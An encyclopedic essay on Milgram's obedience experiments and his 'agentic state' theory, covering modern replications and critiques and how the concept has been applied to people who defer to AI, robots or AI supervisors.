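# Milgram's agentic state, applied to people who defer to AI and to AI that obeys people

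## Milgram's obedience experiments and the agentic state

In social psychology, the agentic state is the condition of a person who sees himself as carrying out another person's wishes and feels responsible to that person, but no longer for the act itself. The American psychologist Stanley Milgram introduced the concept in *Obedience to Authority* (1974) to explain experiments he ran at Yale University in the early 1960s. Ordinary adults had given a protesting stranger what they believed were severe electric shocks because a man in a grey technician's coat told them to go on. Milgram likened their explanations to the defence of the accused at Nuremberg, who said they had only done their duty. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) now apply the concept to people who follow a machine's output or to AI systems that follow people's orders.

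### The procedure and its results

Milgram advertised in New Haven, Connecticut, for volunteers for a study of memory and learning, offering $4 for the hour plus 50 cents carfare. The volunteers included postal clerks, salesmen, engineers and labourers. Each met an experimenter, played by a biology teacher, and a mild-mannered accountant who worked for Milgram but posed as a second volunteer. The participant and the accountant drew lots for the roles of teacher and learner. Both slips were marked "Teacher", so the participant always became the teacher and the accountant the learner.

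The experimenter strapped the learner into a chair in the next room and attached an electrode to his wrist. The teacher sat down at a shock generator with 30 switches, which rose from 15 to 450 volts in steps of 15. The labels ran from "Slight Shock" to "Danger: Severe Shock", and the last two switches were marked only XXX. The teacher received a sample shock of 45 volts, the only real one in the experiment. He then read out word pairs, tested the learner's memory of them, and punished each mistake with a shock one switch higher than the last. The learner followed a script and gave wrong answers about three times in four.

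The learner's protests were scripted too. In the version that became Milgram's standard, the learner mentioned a slight heart condition beforehand. He grunted at 75 volts, complained of the pain at 120, and demanded to be let out at 150. By 270 volts he was screaming. At 300 he refused to answer any more questions, and the experimenter told the teacher to count a missing answer as a wrong one. After 330 he fell silent.

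When a teacher hesitated, the experimenter had four prods, and he used each one only if the one before had failed. He began with "Please continue", then said that the experiment required the teacher to go on, and then that going on was absolutely essential. The fourth prod was "You have no other choice, you must go on." A teacher who still refused could stop without penalty and keep the money, which was paid for coming. If the teacher kept going, the session ended after three shocks at 450 volts.

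Twenty-six of 40 participants went to the end. Milgram's first published result, in *Behavioral Study of Obedience* (1963), was also 26 of 40, though in that version the learner never spoke and only pounded on the wall. Almost nobody had expected so many people to continue. Milgram described the set-up to 110 psychiatrists, students and other adults, and all of them predicted that they themselves would stop. The psychiatrists thought that about one person in a thousand would reach the last switch.

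The two-thirds figure comes from one arrangement of the room, however. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) pooled 21 of Milgram's conditions, with 740 participants, and found that 43.6 per cent went to 450 volts. The rate varied greatly with small changes in who stood where and who gave the order.

| Condition | Went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Standard version: learner audible in the next room | 26 of 40 |
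| Learner in the same room | 16 of 40 |
| Experimenter gives orders by telephone | 9 of 40 |
| Two experimenters, who disagree at 150 volts | 0 of 20 |
| Another person presses the switch | 37 of 40 |
| An apparent fellow volunteer proposes the rising shocks | 4 of 20 |
| Teacher chooses the shock level himself | 1 of 40 |

When the experimenter gave orders by telephone, several teachers gave weaker shocks than he had ordered and assured him that they were raising the level, rather than openly defy him. When one experimenter said stop and the other said go on, 18 of the 20 teachers stopped at that point, and some tried to work out which of the two was the boss. (Haslam and colleagues count 4 of 20 here because they score a second part of the session.) In the condition with 37 of 40, the participant helped to run the memory test while an accomplice of Milgram's worked the generator. Milgram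 compared this role to that of an official who shuffles papers far from the killing.

The last row of the table matters most for choosing a theory. When teachers chose the shock level themselves, their average was between the third and fourth switches, below the level at which the learner first grunted. This condition gave them the same excuse for cruelty as the others, so if an excuse were all they needed, they would have given stronger shocks here too. Milgram concluded that the order caused the behaviour, and the results support him. They do not show how an order has that power over someone who disapproves of it, which Milgram proposed the agentic state to explain.

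### Self-regulating automata

Milgram reached the concept of the agentic state through a thought experiment from cybernetics, the science of regulation and control. In it, automata built to live alone search their surroundings for nourishment and consume what they find. If several share a territory, they will consume one another unless each has an inhibitor that stops it from acting against its own kind. Milgram suggested that conscience is this inhibitor in human beings.

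If the automata act under a coordinator but each still checks every instruction against its own inhibitor, the instructions and inhibitors will sometimes conflict, and the group will not act as one. The difficulty grows with the differences between members. Milgram gave the example of five electric trams whose speed governors brake them at 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 miles an hour. Coupled into a train, they can go no faster than 10. A hierarchy therefore works well only if its members can give up local control when they join it. An automaton that sometimes lives alone and sometimes in a hierarchy needs two modes of operation and a way to switch between them.

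Milgram argued that groups with ranks and a division of labour survived better than crowds, so humans evolved a potential for obedience, which upbringing develops much as it develops the potential for language. He distinguished autonomy, in which people direct themselves, from the agentic state, and called the move into the latter the agentic shift. In cybernetic terms, a self-regulating entity enters the agentic state when it changes internally so that it can function under hierarchical control. In subjective terms, a person is in this state when he defines himself as an instrument of someone of higher status and no longer regards himself as responsible for his actions. Milgram wrote that a person has some choice about entering the state but cannot freely reverse the shift.

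The derivation is weaker than it appears, because it shows only that members of a working hierarchy must usually do as the coordinator directs. People could do this while still judging every order, provided that they found most orders acceptable or thought the common purpose worth some discomfort. Nothing in the argument about automata requires conscience itself to stop operating. Milgram admitted that no one could yet identify the change in the brain, and he relied on the change in attitude that participants reported. He also set a fair test for the concept, which would be superfluous if it did not make the laboratory observations more coherent.

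### How the state begins and what sustains it

People learn to obey long before they enter the agentic state. Parents, schools and employers all reward compliance, and a parent who tells a child not to hit smaller children is also teaching the child to do as it is told. The shift into the agentic state also depends on the immediate situation. The person must see someone as the legitimate authority there, and a coat, a confident manner and the absence of anyone else claiming to be in charge can be enough to give that impression. The person must also have entered that authority's domain. A spectator at a parade does not turn left when the colonel shouts the command. Milgram's participants had entered the laboratory voluntarily, which left them with a sense of obligation. Finally, the orders need a purpose that makes sense of them. In the experiments, that purpose was science, and participants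 let the experimenter define what the shocks meant.

Once a person has shifted into the agentic state, his attention narrows. He hears the experimenter's words clearly, while the learner's cries seem remote. Teachers in the experiments became absorbed in pronouncing the word pairs well and pressing the switches carefully. A person in this state sees the authority as responsible for his actions. On Milgram's account, he still has moral feelings, but he feels pride or shame about how well he is doing the job. He can be in this state before anyone has given him an order. Milgram used "obedience" for the behaviour and "agentic state" for the openness to direction that makes it likely.

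Milgram called the things that then keep the subject in the agentic state binding factors. One is the gradual sequence of shocks. Each switch is only 15 volts above the one before, and stopping means admitting that the earlier shocks were wrong too. Another is politeness, since refusing means openly challenging the experimenter's fitness to be in charge. The prospect of refusing also makes the subject anxious. Milgram invited readers who thought this trivial to address an eminent older professor by his first name.

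Strain works against these forces. It comes from the learner's screams, the teacher's own values, and fear of retaliation or a lawsuit. Disobedience ends strain, but teachers also found easier ways to reduce it. Some looked away or read loudly enough to drown out the cries. Others tapped the switch so that the shock lasted a tenth of the usual half-second, or stressed the right answer as they read. Some blamed the learner for his stupidity. Protest could also reduce strain, because a teacher who had said aloud that the shocks were wrong could think better of himself and continue. One man, whom Milgram calls Fred Prozi, stopped at 375 volts to ask whether the experimenter accepted all responsibility. The experimenter said he did, and Prozi continued to 450.

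Milgram condensed all this into a formula. With *B* for the binding factors, *s* for strain and *r* for whatever relieves it, a person obeys when *B* > *s* − *r* and disobeys when *B* < *s* − *r*. He had no way to measure any of the three independently, so the formula classifies his observations but doesn't predict new ones. Many obedient teachers sweated, trembled or laughed uncontrollably, which is strange in people who have shed responsibility. Milgram replied that their shift was only partial, a light doze compared with the deep sleep that a totalitarian state can induce. He may be right, but if calm shows a complete agentic state and distress an incomplete one, no display of emotion by an obedient participant could count against the theory. Later replications have also found high rates of obedience, though Uzelac and Yang favour a different explanation of them in their textbook chapter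 *Obedience to Authority*, which shares its title with Milgram's book.

### A participant who objected and went on

Pasqual Gino, as Milgram calls him, was a 43-year-old water inspector who took part in the telephone variation. After the 150-volt shock, he rang the experimenter to say that the learner was complaining and wanted to get out. The experimenter told him to continue, and he did. He rang again at 300 volts, when the learner stopped answering, and again after 330, when the room had gone quiet. He later said he had believed the learner was dead, but he continued to 450 volts.

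Most of this fits the theory closely. Gino addressed the experimenter as "Professor" and said afterwards that Yale knew what was going on and knew more than he did, so he had both a legitimate authority and a purpose that justified the shocks. The learner's demand at 150 volts caused strain. Gino dealt with it by reporting the demand to the experimenter, which voiced the objection but left the decision with the experimenter. He had pressed the tenth switch on instruction, so he would have found it hard to say why the eleventh was different. By 300 volts he was asking about procedure, wanting to know what to do when he reached the end of the board. Months later he recalled telling his wife that he had done a good job.

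One of Gino's remarks fits the agentic state less well. He said that the experimenter's absence had made him nervous, and that he would have felt responsible if the learner had passed out, because he was the one giving the shocks. Milgram thought that being alone with the learner had focused responsibility on Gino, who had not accepted it in any wider sense. Even so, Gino felt some responsibility and still obeyed to the last switch.

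Jan Rensaleer, an industrial engineer, also turned to the experimenter at 150 volts and asked what to do. He continued to 255 volts and then refused. When the experimenter told him he had no other choice, he answered that he did. In the interview afterwards he took full responsibility, including for the shocks after the first protest, and said it would be cowardly to pass it to anyone else. He may have felt responsible all along and obeyed anyway, in which case he did not keep going because he had lost his sense of responsibility. Or the feeling may have returned when he refused to continue. An interview held after the session cannot show which is true, and much of Milgram's evidence about responsibility comes from such interviews.

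### Two meanings of "agentic"

The word "agentic" has since acquired a nearly opposite use. According to Merriam-Webster, it now refers mainly to AI agents, although the dictionary also records Milgram's sense. Agentic AI plans and acts over many steps with little supervision. A news report on the word from KEYT, a television station, gives the example of a system that plans and books a whole vacation without direction at each step. Milgram's agentic teacher has let someone else direct his conduct, while an agentic AI system directs more of its own. The noun "agent" can mean one who acts or one who acts on another's behalf, as an estate agent does. A coding agent can be both, since it may choose hundreds of steps itself while taking its goal and standard of success entirely from the user.

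Writers apply Milgram's concept to AI in two ways. In the first, the machine takes the experimenter's place and a human operator takes the teacher's. Audrey Watters, in *Authoritarianism and the Agentic State (and Andor)*, quotes Milgram's definition and asks whether people who use AI see themselves as in control of it or are surrendering to a greater authority. The theory applies here only if the operator treats the machine's output as coming from a legitimate authority and feels less responsible for acting on it.

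In the second case, a person gives the orders and the AI system takes the participant's place at the shock generator. The system might meet Milgram's cybernetic definition, which he originally framed for automata, without meeting his subjective one, which requires something that can regard itself as responsible and then stop doing so.

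## Whether the agentic state explains why people obeyed

Milgram's results could be sound even if his explanation of them is wrong. Several teams have tested whether people still give the shocks when an experimenter tells them to, and mostly they do. It is much harder to test whether people obey because they have stopped feeling responsible. *Participant concerns for the Learner in a Virtual Reality replication* (2018) recounts that Milgram offered several explanations in his early papers and settled on the agentic state only in his 1974 book. *Manufacturing Pessimism*, a critique from 2026, cites archive research suggesting that he adjusted the procedure until it produced high obedience, and that he stressed theory after journal editors called his first submissions a mere demonstration. The theory could still be true, but Milgram built it to fit his own results, so those results cannot be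 its main test.

### Modern replications

Ethics committees would not approve the full procedure today, so in 2009 the American psychologist Jerry Burger stopped at the tenth switch, 150 volts, where the learner first demands to be let out. Thirty-three of Milgram's 40 participants (82.5 per cent) went past that point, and 26 of those 33 continued to 450 volts, so a person who ignores the first demand will probably ignore the later ones. In Burger's study, 70 per cent were ready to go past 150 volts. With about 40 people in each group, the difference between the two studies could easily be due to chance.

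In Poland, Dariusz Dolinski and colleagues (2017) found that 90 per cent of their 80 participants pressed all ten switches. In *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*, Grzyb and Dolinski (2025) found the same rate among 40 people in their standard condition. Petrova (2026), in *Female leaders command equal obedience in a modern replication*, describes a replication that suggests the sex of the experimenter makes no difference.

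Grzyb and Dolinski also tried to make participants feel more responsible. They pointed out that Milgram's "teacher" teaches nothing and only examines and punishes. Someone who had taught the learner should feel partly to blame for his mistakes, and so should be closer to what Milgram called autonomy. So in a second condition, participants spent about eight minutes teaching the learner pairs of syllables before testing him. Of these 40 teachers, 77.5 per cent reached 150 volts, compared with 90 per cent of those who only tested him. The difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.13), and a Bayesian analysis of who pressed all ten switches favoured no difference by about seven to one. The teachers did need significantly more prods. But Grzyb and Dolinski did not ask anyone how responsible they felt, so the teachers' extra reluctance could equally have come from sympathy for a man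 they had just worked with.

Nobody knows how many of the people in these replications would have gone on to 450 volts. Of the 33 people who continued past 150 volts in Milgram's experiment, seven stopped before the end. The learner's worst screams, refusal to answer and final silence all came after 150 volts, so people today might be as willing as Milgram's participants to give a tenth shock but much quicker to refuse a twentieth. The 2025 figures are even harder to interpret because Grzyb and Dolinski cut the learner's demand to be let out, the protest that makes behavior at 150 volts informative.

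Milgram's participants also may not have believed that the shocks were real. *Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram's Obedience Experiments* (Gina Perry and colleagues, 2020) analysed an unpublished study by Milgram's assistant Taketo Murata. In 18 of 23 conditions, participants who fully believed that the learner was in pain gave weaker shocks on average than those who did not. Disbelief may therefore have inflated the obedience rate. However, participants reported their beliefs afterwards, when those who had gone to 450 volts had a motive to remember doubting the shocks.

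Experiments with real shocks avoid this problem. The neuroscientist Emilie Caspar has volunteers give one another mildly painful shocks on her orders. In *A novel experimental approach to study disobedience to authority* (2021), she reports that only 27 of about 800 people disobeyed. Disbelief cannot explain why the rest obeyed. But obeying her was much easier than obeying Milgram's experimenter, because the recipients had agreed to the shocks and nobody thought them dangerous.

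### Responsibility and the fourth prod

If obedient people hand responsibility to the authority, they should say so when asked. Milgram had participants divide responsibility for the learner's suffering among the experimenter, the learner and themselves. Those who had disobeyed assigned 39 per cent to the experimenter and 48 per cent to themselves. Those who had obeyed to the end assigned 38 per cent to the experimenter and 36 per cent to themselves. The obedient participants therefore held the experimenter no more responsible than the disobedient ones did. They took less responsibility themselves and assigned about twice as much to the learner, who had given the wrong answers.

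Grzyb and Dolinski reply that participants gave these ratings after the session, by which time they had begun to reflect and blame themselves. At the shock generator, they may have felt that everything was up to the experimenter. That is possible, but the same doubt applies to the interviews Milgram relied on. In another study, *Conflict experience and resolution underlying obedience to authority*, Götz and colleagues (2023) ordered participants to kill live bugs, and those who obeyed also rated themselves highly responsible.

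The social psychologists Stephen Reicher and Alexander Haslam also argue that people who saw themselves as instruments of the experimenter's will should have obeyed an order at least as readily as a request. Only the fourth of the experimenter's prods ("You have no other choice") was plainly an order, and nobody continued after hearing it.

Grzyb and Dolinski answer that a polite request from someone in authority already works as an order, as requests from an employer do. They add that the fourth prod broke a promise, because the experimenter had said that participants could withdraw at any time. Their own participants were told this at least three times, but Milgram's had a weaker assurance, that the money was theirs simply for coming. A simpler explanation for the fourth prod's failure is that the experimenter used it only on people who had already resisted the other three and were the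 most determined to stop. We can therefore learn little from its failure about how orders compare with requests.

Participants may also have obeyed because they dreaded a confrontation. In a comparison of Milgram's conditions that Grzyb and Dolinski cite, an average of 11 per cent of participants obeyed to the end in conditions where they could stop without starting a clash with the experimenter, compared with 55 per cent where they had to start one. The conditions also differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of confrontation. But Milgram already counted politeness and anxiety among his binding factors. If these are strong enough by themselves, a participant could feel fully responsible, want to stop and still press the next switch, which would make the agentic state unnecessary by Milgram's own test.

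### Engaged followership

Reicher and Haslam reject altogether the idea that participants were passive instruments. (Alexander Haslam is not the Haslam of *Meta-Milgram*.) In their theory, engaged followership, participants went on because they identified with the experimenter and the science he represented, and stopped when they identified more with the learner. On this view, an obedient participant thinks he is helping with something worthwhile.

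Haslam, Reicher and Millard (2015), in *Shock Treatment*, also challenge the theory on historical grounds. Milgram's theory drew support from Hannah Arendt's portrait of Adolf Eichmann, who organised the deportation of Jews to the death camps, as a bureaucrat too busy with train timetables to notice what he was doing. Later research on Eichmann and other perpetrators describes them as knowing what they were doing, believing in it and using their initiative. If that is right, Eichmann was a poor example of the agentic state, but Milgram's participants in New Haven may still have been in it.

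The main evidence from Milgram's own experiments is indirect. In 2012 Reicher, Haslam and a colleague described his conditions to social psychologists and students, who estimated how much participants in each would have identified with the experimenter and with the learner. Obedience had been higher in the conditions where the raters expected more identification with the experimenter. Le and Caspar (2026), in *The Effect of Experimenter Identification on (Dis)Obedience and Its Mechanisms*, object that the raters knew the study was about Milgram and heard beforehand that identification with the experimenter had been high. Grzyb and Dolinski point out that most participants in Milgram's standard version went to 450 volts, even though the experts estimated that they identified more with the learner than with the experimenter.

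Reicher and Haslam's group also gave people a tedious and slightly unpleasant task, matching words such as "lazy" or "cruel" to pictures of ordinary social groups. Prods that appealed to the goals of science were better than other prods at keeping participants going. This supports the theory as an explanation of why people finish a disagreeable task, but no one got hurt, so it does not show whether a good cause also makes people willing to do harm. *Doubting the power of prestige*, from Grzyb and Dolinski's group, is closer to Milgram's situation because its participants believed they were giving shocks. They obeyed as often when the experimenter presented the study as a marketing test as when he presented it as science. Devotion to science therefore cannot have kept them going, unless people identify with market research as readily as with science.

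Le and Caspar tested the theory with real shocks. Seventy people in Ghent took part in pairs and swapped roles halfway. The person giving shocks heard 96 orders, 64 to give a shock and 32 to withhold one, and could choose either action each time. Afterwards, participants rated how strongly they identified with the experimenter, and Le and Caspar divided them into high and low groups. The two groups refused to give shocks at almost the same rate, and the Bayesian analysis favoured no difference by about five to one.

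This is the most direct evidence against engaged followership, but it has limits. Participants rated the experimenter after they had obeyed or disobeyed her, but the theory is about what they felt beforehand. Few of them can have felt very distant from her, since even the low group averaged 4.46 on a scale from 1 to 7. The study might have missed an effect that appears only when people reject the authority or what she stands for.

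Grzyb and Dolinski also argue that committed followers would not have sweated and trembled as Milgram's participants did. This argument is less convincing, because someone who identified with both the experimenter and the learner would have been torn between them.

### Whether obedient participants followed instructions

Both theories assume that obedient participants did what the experimenter asked. Petrova (2026), in *Audio tapes reveal mass rule-breaking in Milgram's obedience experiments*, reports that David Kaposi, a researcher at the Open University in Britain, and David Sumeghy checked this in 2026 against the original tapes, using 136 full recordings from four conditions close to the standard version.

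For every shock, the teacher was supposed to read out the question, say whether the answer was right, announce the voltage, press the switch and read the correct answer aloud. The experimenter had rehearsed these five steps with him and told him to follow them exactly, and the printed instructions stayed on the desk. Kaposi and Sumeghy counted a violation whenever a teacher left out a step or carried it out in a way that defeated its purpose. Some teachers, for instance, read the next question while the learner was screaming and could not hear it.

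Every obedient participant violated the procedure at some point, and on average 48.4 per cent of their sequences contained a violation. Among participants who eventually refused, the average was 30.6 per cent, counting only the sequences completed while they were still giving shocks. Robbins reports in *Milgram's subjects were never aligned*, an essay on the findings, that seven of those who refused had made no mistakes.

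Timing could explain part of the gap between obedient and disobedient participants. Violations became common only when the learner protested, and people who quit early went through fewer of these difficult sequences. But the groups also differed at the same points in the session. Obedient participants talked over the learner's protests in 28.7 per cent of the sequences that contained one, compared with 9.4 per cent for disobedient participants, and they did so more often at every protest. After 330 volts the learner fell silent and the procedure became easy to follow again, but the obedient participants did not go back to following it.

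These results are hard to reconcile with the agentic state, in which a person is supposed to take pride in doing the job well. The tapes show that the people who obeyed to the end did the job worse than those who refused. The results are also hard to reconcile with engaged followership, because a participant who cared about research on memory would have made sure that the learner could hear the question. Reading the question over his screams made a wrong answer and another shock almost certain, and made the test worthless.

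Milgram could reply that many of these violations relieved strain. Leaving out the voltage, for instance, would have spared a teacher a reminder of how strong the shocks had become. But this reply would save only part of the theory, because it implies that participants were following what they thought the experimenter wanted more than his stated instructions. They had some basis for guessing what he wanted, since he rarely corrected a skipped step but prodded them whenever they would not give a shock. Kaposi and Sumeghy suggest that his silence worked as a form of coercion, because the pressure to go on remained after the stated rules had lapsed. However, the tapes record only what people said and did, and stress or forgetfulness could have produced the same violations.

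### Temporal binding under orders

Psychologists have also tried to measure people's sense of agency, the feeling of causing an action and its effects, without relying on what they say about themselves afterwards. In a typical experiment, the participant presses a key, hears a tone 200, 500 or 800 milliseconds later, and estimates the delay. People judge the delay to be shorter after a voluntary press than after an involuntary one, such as when a magnetic pulse to the brain makes the finger move, an effect called temporal binding. Researchers treat a longer estimate as a sign of a weaker sense of agency, and it is hard to see how a participant could adjust the estimate to escape blame.

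Caspar and colleagues first used the method to study obedience in 2016. Participants could earn a few cents for each real shock they gave another person. In some trials they chose freely, and in others the experimenter told them what to do. In *Only giving orders* (Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard, 2018), another participant gave the orders. *The obedient mind and the volitional brain* (Caspar, Beyer and colleagues, 2021) repeated the experiment with half of the participants in a brain scanner. *Obedience induces agentic shifts by increasing the perceived time* (Akyüz, Marien and colleagues, 2024) moved it online and replaced the shocks with taking money from someone. The 2021 figures in the table were converted from published binding scores, using an average true delay of 500 milliseconds.

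| Study | Estimated delay, free choice | Estimated delay, under orders |
|---|---|---|
| Caspar and colleagues, 2016 | 367 ms | 426 ms |
| Caspar and colleagues, 2018 | 437 ms | 487 ms |
| Caspar and colleagues, 2021, outside the scanner | 308 ms | 324 ms |
| Caspar and colleagues, 2021, in the scanner | 427 ms | 426 ms |
| Akyüz and colleagues, 2024 | 348 ms | 370 ms |

Orders usually lengthen the estimates, as one would expect from Milgram's theory, but in the scanner they had no effect on average. Caspar and colleagues suggest that participants there felt less pressure because the experimenter was in another room, as in Milgram's telephone condition. Yet the same participants said they felt far less responsible under orders, and their average rating fell from 855 to 316. A person can evidently feel much less responsible without any change in temporal binding. People whose ratings fell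 more also tended to lose more binding, but the relationship was modest.

The 2018 study also covered the people who gave the orders. Participants' ratings of their own responsibility fell from 89 to 41 per cent when they acted on orders. The commanders said they felt highly responsible, but their estimates of the delay were no shorter than when they only watched, so by this measure they did not gain the agency that the people following their orders lost.

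It is less clear that authority causes the effect. Akyüz and colleagues did not check whether participants believed a real person was losing money, and the estimates were no different when the order was harmless. Binding also weakens, though less, when people follow instructions in neutral tasks that harm nobody, so having no choice may be enough to weaken it. In Le and Caspar's experiment, however, participants were under orders throughout, and binding was weaker when they obeyed an order to give a shock than when they obeyed an order to withhold one or refused an order to give one. So following an order did not by itself reduce the sense of agency in that experiment.

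Even a reliable drop would not show that people obey because they feel less agency over what they do. They might feel less agency because they have obeyed. Le and Caspar found that participants who felt more responsible refused more often, but the link was only just significant (*p* = 0.048) in an exploratory analysis. They also asked about responsibility only once, at the end, when participants who had given many shocks had a reason to play theirs down. A proper test would first change how responsible people feel and then count how many refuse. Grzyb and Dolinski came closest by having participants teach the learner, but could not show that this made more people refuse.

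## People who follow a machine's instructions

Watters treats Milgram's work as "a cultural artifact to think with" and allows that it may be wrong as psychology, so her comparison between AI users and his participants is hard to test. Two decades earlier, the engineer Mary Cummings made a more specific claim about machines and responsibility in *Creating moral buffers in weapon control interface design* (2004) and developed it in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (2006).

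### Moral buffers

Cummings uses the term "moral buffer" for something that lets people distance themselves from the harm they do. Her main examples are weapons. A crew can fire a missile from more than 1,000 miles away, and an operator may soon be able to send it to a new target within minutes, without seeing anyone at the target. She also criticised a military planning program whose help feature was a cheerful cartoon dog, because the dog made planning an attack feel more like a game.

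A computer can also act as a buffer if its users hold it responsible. Hospitals use a program called APACHE to estimate when further treatment of a patient would be futile. Its designers meant doctors to consult it and then decide for themselves. Cummings feared that after a long run of accurate predictions, overworked staff would come to see the program as a legitimate authority and tell themselves that the computer had turned off the life support. She didn't report a case of this happening.

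"Legitimate authority" is Milgram's term, but Cummings mostly uses his experiments to show the effect of distance. She writes that 35 per cent of participants refused to go on when they couldn't see the learner, compared with 70 per cent when they could. The 70 per cent figure comes from a version in which the teacher had to force the learner's hand onto a shock plate. When the learner was just in the same room, 60 per cent refused. Distance still made obedience easier, but a moral buffer doesn't prove an agentic state, because distance would also make harm easier for someone acting on his own initiative. Cummings describes the users of weapon interfaces as decision makers, "not subordinates", and people who hand dishonest tasks to an AI system may have a moral buffer even though they give the orders.

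### Command and expertise

Milgram's theory is about people who defer to someone because he seems to be in charge, even when they think he is wrong. A driver who follows a satnav into a dead end is not obeying it in this sense, because he believes its directions are correct. His mistake is an example of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking for oneself, which requires only that the machine seem reliable.

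Cummings gives a 1999 experiment as a clear example of automation bias. Participants watched gauges while doing a tracking task, and an automated aid sometimes gave them wrong directions. Thirty-nine of 40 followed wrong directions, even though there was contrary evidence and they could have checked. Science in Poland's *People will do harm when a robot tells them to* mentions research on evacuating a burning building, in which most people followed a robot towards a dark room with no visible exit. Their own safety was at stake, so they presumably believed that the robot was leading them to safety.

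Obedience and automation bias should feel different to the person involved. Someone who obeys an order he thinks is wrong will be under strain, while someone who trusts a wrong recommendation has no such conflict, because he hasn't noticed the error. If he does notice it, he will probably stop following the recommendation, whereas many of Milgram's participants continued even after they noticed that something was wrong.

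Milgram argued that people who obey an authority shift responsibility for their actions to it, but automation bias need not involve this shift. A doctor who trusts a faulty blood test may feel entirely responsible for the treatment she chooses but be mistaken about the patient. She may blame the laboratory after the error is discovered, but that is little evidence of how she felt when she made the decision. To show an agentic state towards a machine, an experiment would need to find people who disagree with the machine, follow it anyway, and feel less responsible at the time, rather than just count how many people follow it.

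Deference to knowledge and obedience to authority often mix. Pasqual Gino, the water inspector in Milgram's telephone condition, deferred to Yale's knowledge as well as its authority. Thom Hawkins, who manages AI projects for the US Army, argues in an essay for the Modern War Institute that machines have mainly "expert power" over people, which comes from knowing or doing something the user can't. But in one of his examples, the machine's power came from the employer. A cashier told Hawkins's mother that a paperback cost over a thousand dollars, and when she objected, the cashier shrugged and pointed to the screen. The cashier may not have believed the price, but as Hawkins notes, a cashier's job is to scan the product and report what comes up.

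Experiments on moral advice suggest that AI can persuade people without having any authority over them. In a dissertation at the University of Regensburg, Wolff gave people advice with an explanation on nine dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save others, and then on twenty everyday dilemmas. People gave the advice about as much weight when it came from AI as when it came from a human. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) reports an experiment with 165 people, split between a control group and three groups that saw human opinions, AI recommendations without reasons, or AI recommendations with reasons. The recommendations with reasons influenced moral judgements about as much as human social pressure did, and those without reasons influenced them less. This looks more like persuasion than obedience, since an order doesn't depend on its reasons in the same way.

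### Robots and AI systems in the experimenter's place

Grzyb, Maj and Doliński (2023) ran the closest test of obedience to a machine, reported in *Obedience to robot. Humanoid robot as an experimenter in Milgram paradigm*. They used the shortened procedure that ends at 150 volts. A professor gave the instructions to 20 participants, and a humanoid robot gave them to another 20. In each group, 18 people pressed all ten switches. The two who defied the professor stopped at the seventh and ninth switches, and the two who defied the robot both stopped at the eighth.

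This shows that people will follow a robot's instructions to do something they have been led to believe will hurt someone. It is much weaker evidence that a robot has as much authority as a professor. With only 20 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a real difference of 20 percentage points. The shortened procedure also can't show whether people would stop obeying a robot sooner than a professor at higher voltages.

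Members of the same team found a difference between robot and human supervisors when they replaced the shocks with boring office work. In *Comparing obedience and efficiency in tedious task performance* (Maj, Grzyb and colleagues, 2025), participants changed the extensions of computer files while supervised by either a person or Pepper, a humanoid robot. If they paused for more than ten seconds, the supervisor urged them on. Sixty-three per cent obeyed the robot and 75 per cent the human. According to SWPS University, where the team works, people supervised by the robot also changed 37 per cent fewer files, an average of 224 compared with 355. An earlier experiment with the same kind of task found a larger gap. IEEE Spectrum's *Study Suggests That You Will Obey Your Future Robot Boss* reports that 46 per cent of participants kept renaming files for 80 minutes when instructed by a small, child-like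 robot, compared with 86 per cent when instructed by a human experimenter.

Giving a robot a position of authority may even make it less persuasive. The University of Toronto's *Humanoid robots that behave with less authority are more persuasive* describes an experiment in which the robot Pepper helped 32 volunteers with tasks such as memorising a sequence of items. Pepper influenced them more when the researchers presented it as a peer than as the experimenter. If people deferred to robots mainly because the robots seemed to be in charge, Pepper should have been more persuasive as the experimenter.

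Renaming files harms nobody, but Lanz, Briker and Gerpott (2023), in *Employees Adhere More to Unethical Instructions from Human Than AI Supervisors*, studied instructions to do something wrong. In four experiments with a total of 1,701 participants, people were consistently less willing to follow unethical instructions from an AI supervisor than from a human one. The difference remained in the last experiment, where participants had money at stake. The first experiment suggested that this was because people saw less of a mind in the AI supervisor. Lanz and colleagues then varied how much of a mind the supervisor seemed to have, once with two AI supervisors and once with two humans.

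Xu, Zhao and Yu (2024), in *Employees Adhere Less to Moral Behavior Advice from AI Supervisors*, found that people also follow an AI supervisor less than a human one when it recommends doing the right thing. They trace this to weaker evaluation apprehension, the worry about what the supervisor will think of you. People complied more when the AI supervisor seemed more human. So the people in Lanz and colleagues' experiments may have resisted the AI supervisor because its opinion of them mattered less, rather than because they became more careful about right and wrong when a machine gave the orders. In Milgram's terms, a machine has weaker binding factors, since refusing a program is less embarrassing than refusing a professor to his face.

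Chance and the early stopping point may fully explain why as many people obeyed the robot as the professor in the shock experiment. Participants may instead have been obeying the human researchers behind the robot. They had volunteered for a university study, and scientists had designed the experiment and scripted everything the robot did, so refusing the robot would also have meant refusing the scientists. If most of the authority came from the university, it would matter little whether a robot or a professor gave the instructions. In the experiments on AI supervisors, the supervisor's own standing may have mattered more.

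People may obey a robot because it passes on the authority of the researchers who put it there. Milgram's results make this plausible, since few of his participants went to the end when the instructions came from an apparent fellow volunteer. But institutional backing can't explain everything, because the same university backed Pepper in the file experiment and people still worked less for it. Researchers could test how much the backing matters by telling participants that the robot had devised the punishments itself and that the researchers did not want them to continue. If obedience then collapsed, the robot's authority had come from the researchers.

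### Whether operators feel less responsible

Salatino and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility*, come closer to measuring the state of mind Milgram described. Military cadets played drone operators and decided whether to attack, based on the presence of enemies and the risk to bystanders. They did one block of trials without AI, one with an aggressive AI and one with a conservative AI. The AI's input influenced their decisions in the morally difficult trials. They also reported feeling less responsible when they worked with either system.

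That fall in responsibility is consistent with an agentic state, but the AI systems only supported the cadets, who still had to decide whether to attack, and people can feel less responsible simply because they have had help. *Don't blame me* (2026), a study of people who oversee AI systems, found something similar. Participants who had a real choice divided responsibility between themselves, the AI system and its developer. The study also warns that allowing overseers only to approve or ignore a recommendation may make decisions more accurate while undermining the overseers' moral responsibility. An organisation could then have a human overseer who would be hard to hold responsible for the result.

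How human a machine seems may also affect how much responsibility people keep. In *Whose Job Is It Anyway*, people who worked with a machine-like robot kept more responsibility for completing the task than those who worked with a humanoid one, especially when the machine-like robot was their subordinate. The experiment examined responsibility for success, and people may divide blame for harm differently.

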